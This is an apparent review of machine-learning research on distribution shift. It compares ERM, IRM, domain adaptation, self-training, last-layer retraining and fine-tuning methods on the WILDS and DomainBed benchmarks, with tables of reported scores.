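No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. But IRM's result on Colored MNIST depended heavily on which one was used. In that dataset, the link between color and label differs between domains, and IRM is designed to keep models from relying on such links. With settings chosen on held-out training images, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM can therefore work on the problem it was built for, but only if someone already knows which settings suit the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

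They also doubted that datasets of images such as cartoons were realistic enough, and suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test. WILDS included such images, along with text, code and molecules. The methods failed on both benchmarks, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of either one was the cause.

### What helped more than the specialized methods

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from an even larger experiment. They trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets, including the camera traps and tumor images from WILDS. They also controlled the type of shift. In one setting, an irrelevant attribute such as color was correlated with the label in training but not in testing. In another, some values of the attribute were rare in training, and in a third they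 were missing.

Data augmentation and pre-training on ImageNet often helped a lot. Methods designed to make features independent of the domain, including CORAL and IRM, helped in some cases but were rarely much better than simple augmentation. No method was best everywhere. Pre-training was among the best methods when some values were missing from training, but this result came from the artificial datasets, and pre-training was not the best method on either of the two WILDS datasets.

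Wiles and colleagues present this as progress over ERM, in contrast to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already trained their ERM models on augmented images and, on the realistic datasets, fine-tuned a large pretrained network. Wiles and colleagues counted these techniques as improvements on ERM. Both papers found that these general techniques helped more than the methods designed for distribution shift.

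*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) later compared 26 methods and got similar results. On three WILDS image datasets, pre-trained networks averaged 57.9% with IRM, 64.4% with Group DRO and 68.3% with ordinary augmentation.

### Adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples

The methods in the 2021 comparison were trained without any data from the new domain. In practice, people often have plenty of data from the new domain but no labels. A hospital, for instance, accumulates slides in its normal work, but labelling them takes an expert pathologist. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) therefore added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. It left out the code dataset, where the label is the next piece of code and so is always known, and the cell images,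 for which unlabelled data are rarely available.

They tested three families of methods. The first makes the features of labelled and unlabelled data similar. It includes CORAL, which now compared the labelled data with the unlabelled data, and DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks). DANN trains a second network to predict whether an image's features came from the labelled or the unlabelled set, while the main network learns features that make this difficult to predict.

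Methods in the second family, self-training, have the model label the new data and then learn from those labels. Pseudo-Label does this continuously during training. FixMatch labels a lightly altered copy of a picture, such as a mirrored one, and trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student works in longer rounds. A teacher model trains fully on the labelled data and labels the new data, and then a student model trains on both.

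The third family, self-supervision, pre-trains the network on the unlabelled data with a task that needs no labels and then fine-tunes it on labelled source data. For images, Sagawa and colleagues used SwAV, which trains the network to put several altered crops of one picture in the same cluster. For text, they hid 15% of the words and word pieces and trained the model to fill them in.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Self-supervision |
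|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
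| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

The best result was on the tumor images, where SwAV raised accuracy at the test hospital from 82.0% to 91.4%. The same model scored 92.3% on held-out patches of the training hospitals' slides, so SwAV almost closed the gap between the training and test hospitals. It also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to 2.0. However, SwAV used unlabelled slides from the test hospital. The result is encouraging for a hospital that can supply slides before it uses the model, but it does not show that the model would work at a hospital that supplied none.

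Augmentation had an even larger effect on the tumor images, where it raised ERM's score by 11 points, from 70.8%, without any unlabelled data. Sagawa and colleagues note that the augmentation includes random color changes, which imitate the different stains that hospitals use. Yet Wiles and colleagues had found that random color changes made results worse on the same dataset. The two teams used different networks, and scores on this dataset vary a lot between runs, but neither paper explains the contradiction.

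On the satellite images of land use, Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%, and SwAV raised it to 36.3%. These gains are modest compared with the 58.7% that ERM reached when it also had the true labels of the extra images. On the other six datasets, no method clearly beat ERM, even though the methods that use unlabelled data during training had about twice as much computing time.

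The result on the camera trap dataset was surprising because the dataset included unlabelled pictures from 3,215 additional cameras, about ten times the number in the labelled data, but none of these pictures came from the test cameras. Both successes involved unlabelled images from the target distribution. The village, wheat, molecule and review datasets also had unlabelled target data, so having such data was not sufficient for success.

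### The same methods on photographs and sketches

Sagawa and colleagues worried that they might have programmed the methods badly, so they also ran them on DomainNet, a standard benchmark with about 600,000 pictures in six styles. They trained the models on labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches, then tested whether the models could recognize the objects in other sketches.

| Method | Accuracy on sketches | Difference from ERM |
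|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9% | |
| FixMatch | 50.2% | +14.3 |
| Noisy Student | 39.7% | +3.8 |
| DANN | 39.4% | +3.5 |
| SwAV | 38.2% | +2.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 36.1% | +0.2 |
| CORAL | 33.6% | −2.3 |

Five of the six methods beat ERM, although Pseudo-Label only barely did. FixMatch was 14 points better than ERM on sketches but 11 points worse on tumor images. This comparison is the most direct evidence that gains on the older benchmarks did not carry over to WILDS, because the same team ran nearly the same code on both.

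The methods' ranking on DomainNet did not carry over to WILDS either. Across ERM and the six other methods, the rank correlation with DomainNet is 0 for the tumor images, 0 for the land-use images and 0.32 for the camera traps. The tumor and land-use rankings agree much better with each other, with a correlation of 0.79. Seven methods are too few for precise figures, but this looks very different from ImageNet, whose ranking of networks stayed the same on a deliberately messy dataset with other categories. A researcher who chose a method by its DomainNet score in 2021 would have picked FixMatch, which did worse than ERM on all four WILDS datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tried it.

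The comparison with DomainNet is imperfect because Sagawa and colleagues tested only one of its many possible pairs of styles. They also chose settings using labelled pictures from the target, which is usual on DomainNet but which they did not allow on WILDS, so some of the gains on sketches may come from easier tuning. In DomainBed, tuning on the test domain raised most methods' averages by 2 or 3 points, about as much as DANN, Noisy Student and SwAV gained on DomainNet. Tuning seems less likely to explain FixMatch's 14-point gain, though IRM's jump on Colored MNIST shows that it occasionally makes that much difference.

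### Were the tests fair to the methods?

Koh and colleagues point out that most of the methods were made for other problems. This explains Group DRO's results well, since it did best on the one dataset that matched its purpose. It explains CORAL's results less well. Sun and Saenko designed CORAL for unlabelled target data, but in the follow-up it had unlabelled data on six datasets, including target data on five, and did worse than ERM on all six. It doesn't explain IRM's results at all, because IRM was made for domain generalization and had some of the worst results there.

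Tuning is a more serious problem. Methods that use unlabelled data have more settings than ERM, but Sagawa and colleagues tried only ten random combinations for each method on each dataset. They did not tune SwAV's pre-training at all, so better settings could well improve some of the scores. Researchers also disagree about how to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results by using the training domains, whereas Koh and colleagues did as well or better with separate validation domains, perhaps because WILDS has many more domains that resemble one another. But users face the same difficulty. A hospital without labelled slides of its own cannot find the settings that would work there, so a method that depends on those settings does not solve its problem.

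The lack of good augmentation outside photographs explains some of the failures. Noisy Student and SwAV, the two methods that succeeded, rely on altered copies of a picture that keep the same label. Mirroring a picture of a tumor doesn't change its label, but changing an atom may change a molecule's properties, and cropping a picture of a wheat field can cut off wheat heads the model is supposed to find. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran Noisy Student on wheat and molecules without augmentation, and did not run SwAV on them. Those results are little evidence of how the methods would do with suitable augmentation. On the village images, both methods had augmentation and still did worse than ERM.

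Together, the tests show that a method that did well on digits, cartoons or sketches can't be expected to beat well-tuned ERM on a realistic shift. They leave open whether a model can learn from the differences between domains. The follow-up hardly tested this, because Sagawa and colleagues treated all the labelled data as one source, even where they knew which camera had taken each picture. They also chose older methods from CORAL's family, and named several newer ones that can use many separate domains but left them for others to try.

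## How much does training on labelled data from the new distribution help?

Labelled data from the target distribution can help far more than the specialized methods did, but how much depends on the shift. On satellite images, it raised accuracy in the worst region by 24 points, while the best method that used the same images without labels raised it by 3. On product reviews, it added about two points. Smaller experiments suggest that about a hundred labelled examples are sometimes enough, if training changes the right part of the network.

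### Adding labels to the training set

The main WILDS experiments with target labels train one model on source and target data together, instead of fine-tuning a finished model on the target data. For their mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the source data with target data. Sagawa and colleagues kept all the source data and added target data to it. They could do this for four datasets because the "unlabelled" examples were labelled examples whose labels they had hidden. Training with those labels roughly showed how well self-training would work if the model never predicted a wrong label.

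| Dataset | Labels added | Source of the added labels | ERM | ERM with added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (land use) | 173,208 | Target distribution | 34.8 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 710,668 | Other cameras | 32.2 | 44.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1,551,515 | Other comments | 66.6 | 69.4 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 268,761 | Target distribution | 54.2 | 56.4 |

Only the land-use images and the reviews came from the target distribution. The extra camera-trap pictures came from cameras outside the test set, so the 11.8-point gain on new cameras comes from more pictures and more varied backgrounds. Part of that gain reflects a better model overall, since macro F1 on the familiar cameras also rose, from 47.0 to 54.6. The gap between familiar and new cameras shrank only from 14.8 points to 10.6.

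On land use, most of the gain was specific to the new period. Accuracy on held-out images from the old period rose by 4.8 points, compared with 23.9 points on those from the new period.

For the reviews, target labels helped more than a much larger number of other labels. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a model with 2.9 million reviews by other reviewers, more than ten times the number of target reviews. It scored 54.7, compared with 56.4 for the model trained with the target reviews. Both gains are small, however. With 75 test reviews per reviewer, even the target labels added fewer than two correct answers for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

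The small gains on comments and reviews are not surprising, because adding data in the same proportions does not increase a small group's weight in the average error.

### Good features, wrong weights

Few users could label 173,208 satellite images. Far fewer might be enough if a network already detects the right features in an image and only weights them wrongly. A typical image network has 25 million adjustable numbers, but its last layer turns 2,048 features into an answer, so a yes-or-no task needs only about 2,000 weights there. Learning those weights takes far fewer examples than learning the whole network.

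Waterbirds, a dataset of birds that researchers pasted onto photographs of landscapes, shows how this could work. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Suppose a network has just two features. The first, b, is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and it is right 90% of the time. The second, g, is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and the mistakes in b have nothing to do with the background, the best last layer for the training data is

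score = ln(0.90/0.10) × b + ln(0.95/0.05) × g ≈ 2.2b + 2.9g

where a positive score means "waterbird". A duck standing on land gets 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the network calls it a landbird even though b is right. The background wins whenever the two features disagree. The network is therefore right on 95% of pictures like those in the training set, and on none of the pictures with an unusual background.

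If we retrain only the last layer, on pictures in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, the background no longer predicts the kind of bird. Its weight becomes ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, and the score becomes 2.2b. The duck on land now scores +2.2, and accuracy is 90% on every combination of bird and background, even though the features are unchanged. However, accuracy on pictures like the original training set falls from 95% to 90%.

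Some real networks behave much like this, even though they have thousands of features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. One network was 73.8% accurate on the worst group of ordinary test pictures, but 93.7% accurate when the same birds appeared on plain grey. Another, trained without any pictures of birds on the "wrong" background, was 38.4% accurate on the worst group of ordinary pictures and 94% accurate on grey.

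### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues then tried the remedy from the example. They trained a network on the source data and replaced its last layer with one trained on held-out data containing equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds this took about 500 labelled pictures. They also used the comments from WILDS; CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities; and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

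| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The held-out data mattered most on the comments. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead used a balanced sample of comments that the network had already trained on, accuracy on the worst group was only 58.0%. This is probably because a network fits its own training examples too well for the last layer to learn from them which features are reliable on new ones. A third version used the minority groups' comments only to train the last layer, not the features. Its accuracy on the worst group was 66.5%, which supports this explanation.

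Retraining more of the network did not help. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 88.3% with a new last layer, 83.0% with a new final block of layers, and 77.8% with the whole network trained from scratch on the balanced data. High accuracy was also possible without the source data. On Waterbirds, a network pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned only on the few hundred balanced pictures reached 89.3%, less than four points below the best result.

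All four of these datasets have subpopulation shifts. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested the same idea on domain generalization. On several DomainBed datasets, they trained networks on all domains but one, froze the features, and trained a new last layer on every domain, including the one left out. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best methods that used no target data, and usually close to that of a network trained end to end on all the domains. Retraining the last layer did not work reliably on features from ImageNet training alone, so the networks had learned something useful about the target from the source domains.

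Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that retraining the last layer on a small amount of target data would give excellent performance. Their experiment did not test this, because they trained the new last layer on 80% of the target domain's images. For the sketches in DomainNet, that is about 55,000 labelled images.

Some evidence also counts against retraining only the last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained models could still rely on misleading cues.

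### Fine-tuning on a hundred labels

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned models on very few target labels from two WILDS datasets. They took CLIP, a network OpenAI pre-trained on captioned pictures from the web, and trained it on the source data. They then fine-tuned it on 100 tissue patches from the test hospital, half of them with tumors, or on 62 satellite images from Africa, one for each type of land use. In each run they changed only some of the layers. They also compared SGD and AdamW, two standard algorithms for adjusting a network's weights.

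| Layers fine-tuned on target data | Tumors, SGD | Tumors, AdamW | Land use, SGD | Land use, AdamW | Land use, AdamW, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| First layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
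| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

With SGD, 100 labels raised accuracy on tumors by up to 9.4 points. SwAV had achieved the same gain from unlabelled slides, although the two experiments used different networks. On land use, 62 labels also gave a gain of up to 9.4 points.

The best layers to change were different in the two cases, and neither was the last layer. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the two shifts affect different layers. Hospitals differ in lighting and color, which affect the raw pixels and so the first layer, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers detect. Changing the last layer worked best on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the cues stay the same and only their link to the answer changes.

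A simple calculation shows why the first layer can be the right place. Suppose the first layer multiplies an image x by a table of weights B, and the new hospital's scanner turns every image x into Ax, where A is a change that can be reversed. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ gives

BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx

so every later layer receives what it would have received from the old scanner. A new last layer may not be able to repair the damage, because the old first layer may already have lost information that the answer depends on. Lee and colleagues also checked this by damaging a network on purpose. They added noise to the weights in the first of its three blocks and then retrained different parts. Retraining the damaged block restored accuracy to 92.5%, and retraining everything restored it to 87.8%. Retraining only the last layer left it at 33.7%.

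So the features are already good enough for some shifts but not others. This makes a small number of labels harder to use, because one has to know which layers to change. Lee and colleagues tried to automate the choice by taking larger steps in layers where fitting the target data required relatively large changes. On seven other datasets, this did at least as well as fine-tuning the whole network, but usually worse than fine-tuning the best single block.

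The target labels look less valuable in the results with AdamW. The tumor model was 96.2% accurate without any labels from the test hospital, higher than the SGD model's accuracy with 100 labels. Adding labels then raised its accuracy by at most 0.7 points. On land use, switching to the larger network helped more than the 62 labels did. Much of the error that a few target labels correct may therefore come from poor training on the source data.

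The label counts are also a little too low. For the tumors, the team used another 100 labelled patches from the test hospital to choose settings. A reader who picks the best row of the table is also using the test labels to choose the layers.

### Where target labels help little or do harm

Fine-tuning on a small number of labelled examples can work less well than adapting without labels. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data*, Sahoo, Shanmugam and Guttag (2020) changed the brightness or contrast of small photographs. Their method, which needs no labels, trains a second network to adjust each picture so that the original model becomes more confident in its answer. It beat fine-tuning the whole model when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures from the new distribution, and fine-tuning the last layer when there were fewer than 4,000.

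These thresholds probably don't apply to most real shifts. The method relies on knowing in advance that only brightness, contrast or rotation could have changed, which a hospital would not know. Sahoo and colleagues also did not try fine-tuning only the first layers, where a change in brightness should matter. On similar pictures with noise and blur, Lee and colleagues got an improvement by fine-tuning the first layers with as few as one labelled picture per category.

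Fine-tuning on so few examples can also make a model much less accurate. Fine-tuning all of the smaller network on 62 satellite images lowered its accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%. Changing only the later layers avoided this drop.

Accuracy on minority groups depends partly on which examples are labelled. Training with labels for the 1.55 million extra comments in WILDS, almost six times the original training set, raised accuracy on the worst group to 69.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% by retraining only the last layer on balanced samples from a set of about 45,000 comments, though with a somewhat larger language model. In the same comparison, Group DRO, a specialized method that used group labels for the original training data, did about as well as retraining with the additional labels, reaching 69.9%.

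Wrong labels do more damage when there are few labels. With one labelled image for each type of land use, a single mistake leaves that type without a correct example. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of systematic ones. Sagawa and colleagues warn that the toxicity labels in CivilComments can be biased. If raters tend to call harmless comments toxic when they mention a certain group, a model trained on more of those labels will learn the bias more thoroughly, and its test score may go up.

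In the last-layer experiments, average accuracy on the original mix of groups also fell, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. A hospital can avoid this loss by keeping both models and using each on the kind of slide it was trained for. A website that receives all kinds of comments can't do this, so it has to decide how many extra mistakes on common comments to accept in exchange for fewer on rare ones.

Labels also cannot prepare a model for a shift that nobody foresaw, and labelling the most extreme examples available does not reliably cover milder ones. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tested this by training networks on normal pictures together with strongly altered ones. For handwritten digits, training on strong noise also protected against weaker noise, but training on large rotations did not protect against smaller ones, and training on the largest could even make a network worse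 at the smallest. Training on photographs altered to look as if they were taken in very dark conditions lowered accuracy on moderately dark photographs and even on normal ones. Training on mild shifts does not reliably protect against more severe ones either. Among networks trained only on clean and slightly noisy digits, the ones that did best at one noise level lost more than 10% of their accuracy when the noise became slightly stronger.

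All of these experiments used image networks or, for text, the language model BERT (2018) and a smaller version of it (2019). The results are weak evidence about today's language models, whose pretraining covers far more of the kinds of data they are later used on.

### Is it cheating to use target labels?

Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves call training on the target domain "cheating", because domain generalization assumes that no such data exist. On this view, using target labels replaces the problem with an easier one. A model's accuracy at a hospital whose slides it was trained on shows nothing about how it would do at the next hospital, so WILDS is right to keep such models out of its main ranking.

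Doing well on a new distribution without labels from it also remains hard. If the features are good enough, training on the source domains alone should be able to produce a better last layer. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried this by rescaling each domain's features to have the same average and spread before training the last layer. This gained about 3 points over ERM on a dataset of household objects, far less than the target labels had added. It lost 3.6 points on one domain of another dataset.

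But a hospital only needs a model that works on its own slides, and it should label some of them anyway, because it has no other direct way to measure the model's accuracy there. If the model is right 90% of the time, 100 labelled patches give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of 3 percentage points. After that, labelling a second batch for training takes little extra work. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly argue that researchers might as well train on examples with group labels, since nearly all methods for this kind of problem already use such examples to choose their settings.

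The objection is stronger when there are many target domains or when the user wants to avoid collecting labels in the first place. Collecting 100 labels for each of the 3,215 extra cameras in WILDS would require more than 320,000 labels, and ecologists keep setting up new cameras. For the molecules in WILDS, there is only one test molecule per scaffold, so getting a label from its domain means running the laboratory test that the model was supposed to replace.

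## What has raised WILDS scores since 2021?

Most of the improvement on camera traps and satellite images has come from larger pre-trained networks, and a smaller part from better ways of fine-tuning them. Between 2021 and January 2024, the best score on new cameras rose from 31.0 to 52.0, and the best accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 51.8%. Accuracy on tumor images from the test hospital rose faster, from 70.3% to about 96%, and much of that gain came from data augmentation. Methods that use domain labels have added little outside the tumor images.

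### From one record to the next

*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier leaderboard entries for camera traps next to its own result. The table adds the 2021 baseline. All scores are macro F1.

| Method | Network | Main change | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (2021) | ResNet-50 | | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Copy-Paste | ResNet-50 | Data augmentation | 50.2 | 36.5 |
| ERM | PNASNet | Larger network | 52.8 | 38.5 |
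| ERM | ViT-L | Larger network | 55.8 | 41.4 |
| Model Soups | ViT-L | Averaging the weights of over 70 fine-tuned models | 57.6 | 43.3 |
| FLYP | ViT-L, sharper images | Fine-tuning method | 59.9 | 46.0 |
| AutoFT | ViT-L, sharper images | Fine-tuning method | 63.5 | 52.0 |

ViT-L is a large vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. With ERM, it scored 10.4 points higher than the default network. Copy-Paste gained 5.5 points without changing the network. It pastes animals onto empty backgrounds from other cameras, which makes the background less useful for predicting the species.

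Choi and colleagues also tested a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, and their results separate the effect of the network from that of the fine-tuning method. On new cameras, the smaller network scored 35.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.3 with AutoFT, a gain of 4.3 points. With AutoFT, the larger network scored 52.0, another 12.7 points higher. On satellite images, AutoFT added 3.1 points and the larger network added about 9.5.

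The satellite records came in a similar order. ERM with augmentation reached 35.7% with the default network, and ERM with ViT-L reached 46.1%. The next records were 47.6% from Model Soups, 50.3% from Freeze-Embed, which keeps the network's first layer fixed during fine-tuning, and 51.8% from AutoFT. The best result listed for the default network was 42.8%, from Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, which needs labelled held-out data.

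AutoFT searches for a training objective by trial and error. The objective is a weighted sum of nine terms, including the usual penalty for wrong answers and a penalty for moving the network far from its pre-trained weights. AutoFT tries 500 weightings of these terms. For each, it fine-tunes the network for ten steps and tests it on 1,000 labelled pictures from the validation cameras, which it never trains on. It then fine-tunes the network fully with the weighting that scored best.

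Most of AutoFT's advantage seems to come from those 1,000 pictures. When Choi and colleagues chose the objective using pictures from the training cameras instead, the smaller network scored 35.8 on new cameras, barely above the 35.0 from ordinary fine-tuning. With pictures from the validation cameras, it scored 38.3. An objective chosen for satellite images also helped little with camera traps, scoring 35.5. AutoFT therefore adapts training to one kind of shift more than it improves training in general.

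Nobody seems to have published a higher score on either dataset since January 2024. Later papers have mostly used smaller networks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reached 38.1 on camera traps and 42.8% on satellite images with ViT-B/16. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reached 39.3 on camera traps, the same as AutoFT. The improvement looks much bigger in that paper because its ordinary fine-tuning scored only 22.3. The paper also describes a test set of 91 cameras, while the official one has 48, so the scores may not be comparable.

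### Imitating another hospital's stain

On tumor images, the 2021 follow-up raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% with general augmentation. In Wizwand's list of published results, *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, ERM scores 92.1% with augmentation targeted at the differences between hospitals. The best entry, from July 2024, scores 95.4%. Lee and colleagues had done slightly better in 2022 by fine-tuning CLIP on the training hospitals, which got 96.2% at the test hospital before they added any target labels.

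MBDG, which uses domain labels, learns to change an image so that it looks as if it came from another domain, then trains the classifier to give the same answer for both versions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that MBDG beat earlier methods by more than 20 points on tumor images but by only about one point on satellite images. This difference is plausible because recoloring a slide imitates a different stain quite well, while no simple change to a satellite image from 2012 can show what a city will have built by 2017.

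*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used domain labels differently. It trained a separate classifier for each year of satellite images and gave more weight to the years whose images looked most like the test images. Overall accuracy rose from 46.7% with ERM to 50.2%, but weighting every year equally already gave 49.7%. Accuracy in the worst region rose only from 30.7% to 31.5%, a gain within the variation between training runs, and remained below the 32.3% that ERM scored in 2021.

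### Better on familiar data, better on new data

In the camera-trap table, scores on familiar cameras (ID) and new cameras (OOD) have a correlation of 0.99. From the first row to the last, the score on familiar cameras rose by 16.5 points and the score on new cameras by 21.0, so the gap shrank by only 4.5 points. Most of the progress on new cameras therefore came from models that were better at recognizing animals on any camera.

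*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) had found this pattern on many datasets. For camera traps, John Miller and colleagues trained ten network designs with various settings, both from scratch and starting from ImageNet pre-training, and plotted each model's OOD score against its ID score. The points fell close to a line, which is straightest after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

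Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from Recht and colleagues' model of ImageNet scores. In that model, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) on any test set is a linear function of a network's skill, so plotting the values for two test sets against each other must give a straight line. We should therefore expect a line if a single kind of skill determines both scores.

Researchers can judge whether a method helps specifically with distribution shift by measuring how far above the line it moves a model, a distance they call effective robustness. A method that only moves a model along the line has improved the model in general. For camera traps, models pre-trained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) found that effective robustness there depended mainly on the number of pre-training images,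 and much less on their variety. In the 2021 experiments, changing weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, also appeared to alter the line for fine-tuned models.

The tumor images are the clearest exception. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a rerun of the standard WILDS model was 96.6% accurate on held-out images from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen hospitals. SwAV, in the 2021 follow-up, had scored lower on the training hospitals' slides but far higher (91.4%) at the test hospital, so choosing by ID score would have picked the wrong model. A model that relies on the stain can do very well on slides from its training hospitals, so its ID score is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on a new stain.

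### How fine-tuning can damage a good network

Fine-tuning on source data usually improves the in-distribution score, but it can overwrite features that would have helped on new data. In 2022 Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole network with training only its last layer. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher on familiar data and 7 points lower on new data.

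A tiny network shows how this happens. Its output is b × v, where b is a feature from the early layers and v is the weight in the last layer. Suppose pre-training has set b to 1 for both a fox on grass and a fox on snow, using separate weights for each. The correct output is 1 in both cases, but the training pictures show foxes only on grass. The last layer is new, so v starts at 0.

If we train only v, it rises to 1, and the output is right on both grass and snow. If we train everything in small steps, the grass feature and v grow together. Such steps keep b² − v² at its starting value of 1, so training stops where

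b × v = 1 and b² − v² = 1

which gives b ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The output for grass is now 1.27 × 0.79 = 1. But no training picture showed snow, so the snow feature is still 1, and its output is only 0.79. The early layers changed to make up for a bad last layer, and they changed only for the kind of picture in the training set.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy was to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. The errors are already small when fine-tuning begins, so it changes the early layers less. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) introduced FLYP, which doesn't add a new last layer. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, and FLYP continues that training with captions made from the labels, such as "a photo of an ocelot".

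Choi and colleagues tried these methods on the smaller CLIP network. The first column of scores is an average over five variants of ImageNet, such as sketches and artistic renditions.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet variants | Camera traps (new cameras) | Satellite images (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Last layer only | 57.2 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| Whole network | 54.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
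| Last layer, then whole network | 60.5 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 60.2 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| AutoFT | 61.5 | 38.3 | 42.3 |

The results on the ImageNet variants fit Kumar and colleagues' account well. Full fine-tuning made CLIP worse than it was with no fine-tuning, but training the last layer first made it better than it was originally. On the two WILDS datasets, however, full fine-tuning beat training only the last layer by 4 and 9 points, and training the last layer first made little difference. CLIP was so poor at these tasks to begin with that full fine-tuning had more room to improve it and less existing ability to damage.

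Morelli and colleagues measured the damage directly with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal signals down into features people can often recognize, such as "ladder" or "red paint". After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP shared only 19% of its active features with the original network. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, a popular remedy called WiSE-FT, raised this to 43%.

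They then compared two ways to limit the damage. A simple penalty on any change in the network's output features raised the satellite score from 40.2% to 42.8%, but scored 34.7 on camera traps, compared with 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Their own method lets the network change the strength of existing features and penalizes it for using new ones. It did no better than the simple penalty on satellite images but reached 38.1 on camera traps, with a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs. WiSE-FT with equal weights lowered the camera-trap score to 30.8. So keeping a network close to its pre-trained state helps only as far as that state was already useful for the task.

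### Missing conditions and misleading cues

Pre-training does not help equally with every kind of shift. In 2024 Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Joshua Vendrow and Aleksander Madry proposed the rule of thumb that pre-training helps when the new data contain conditions missing from the training data, but not when the training data contain a misleading cue.

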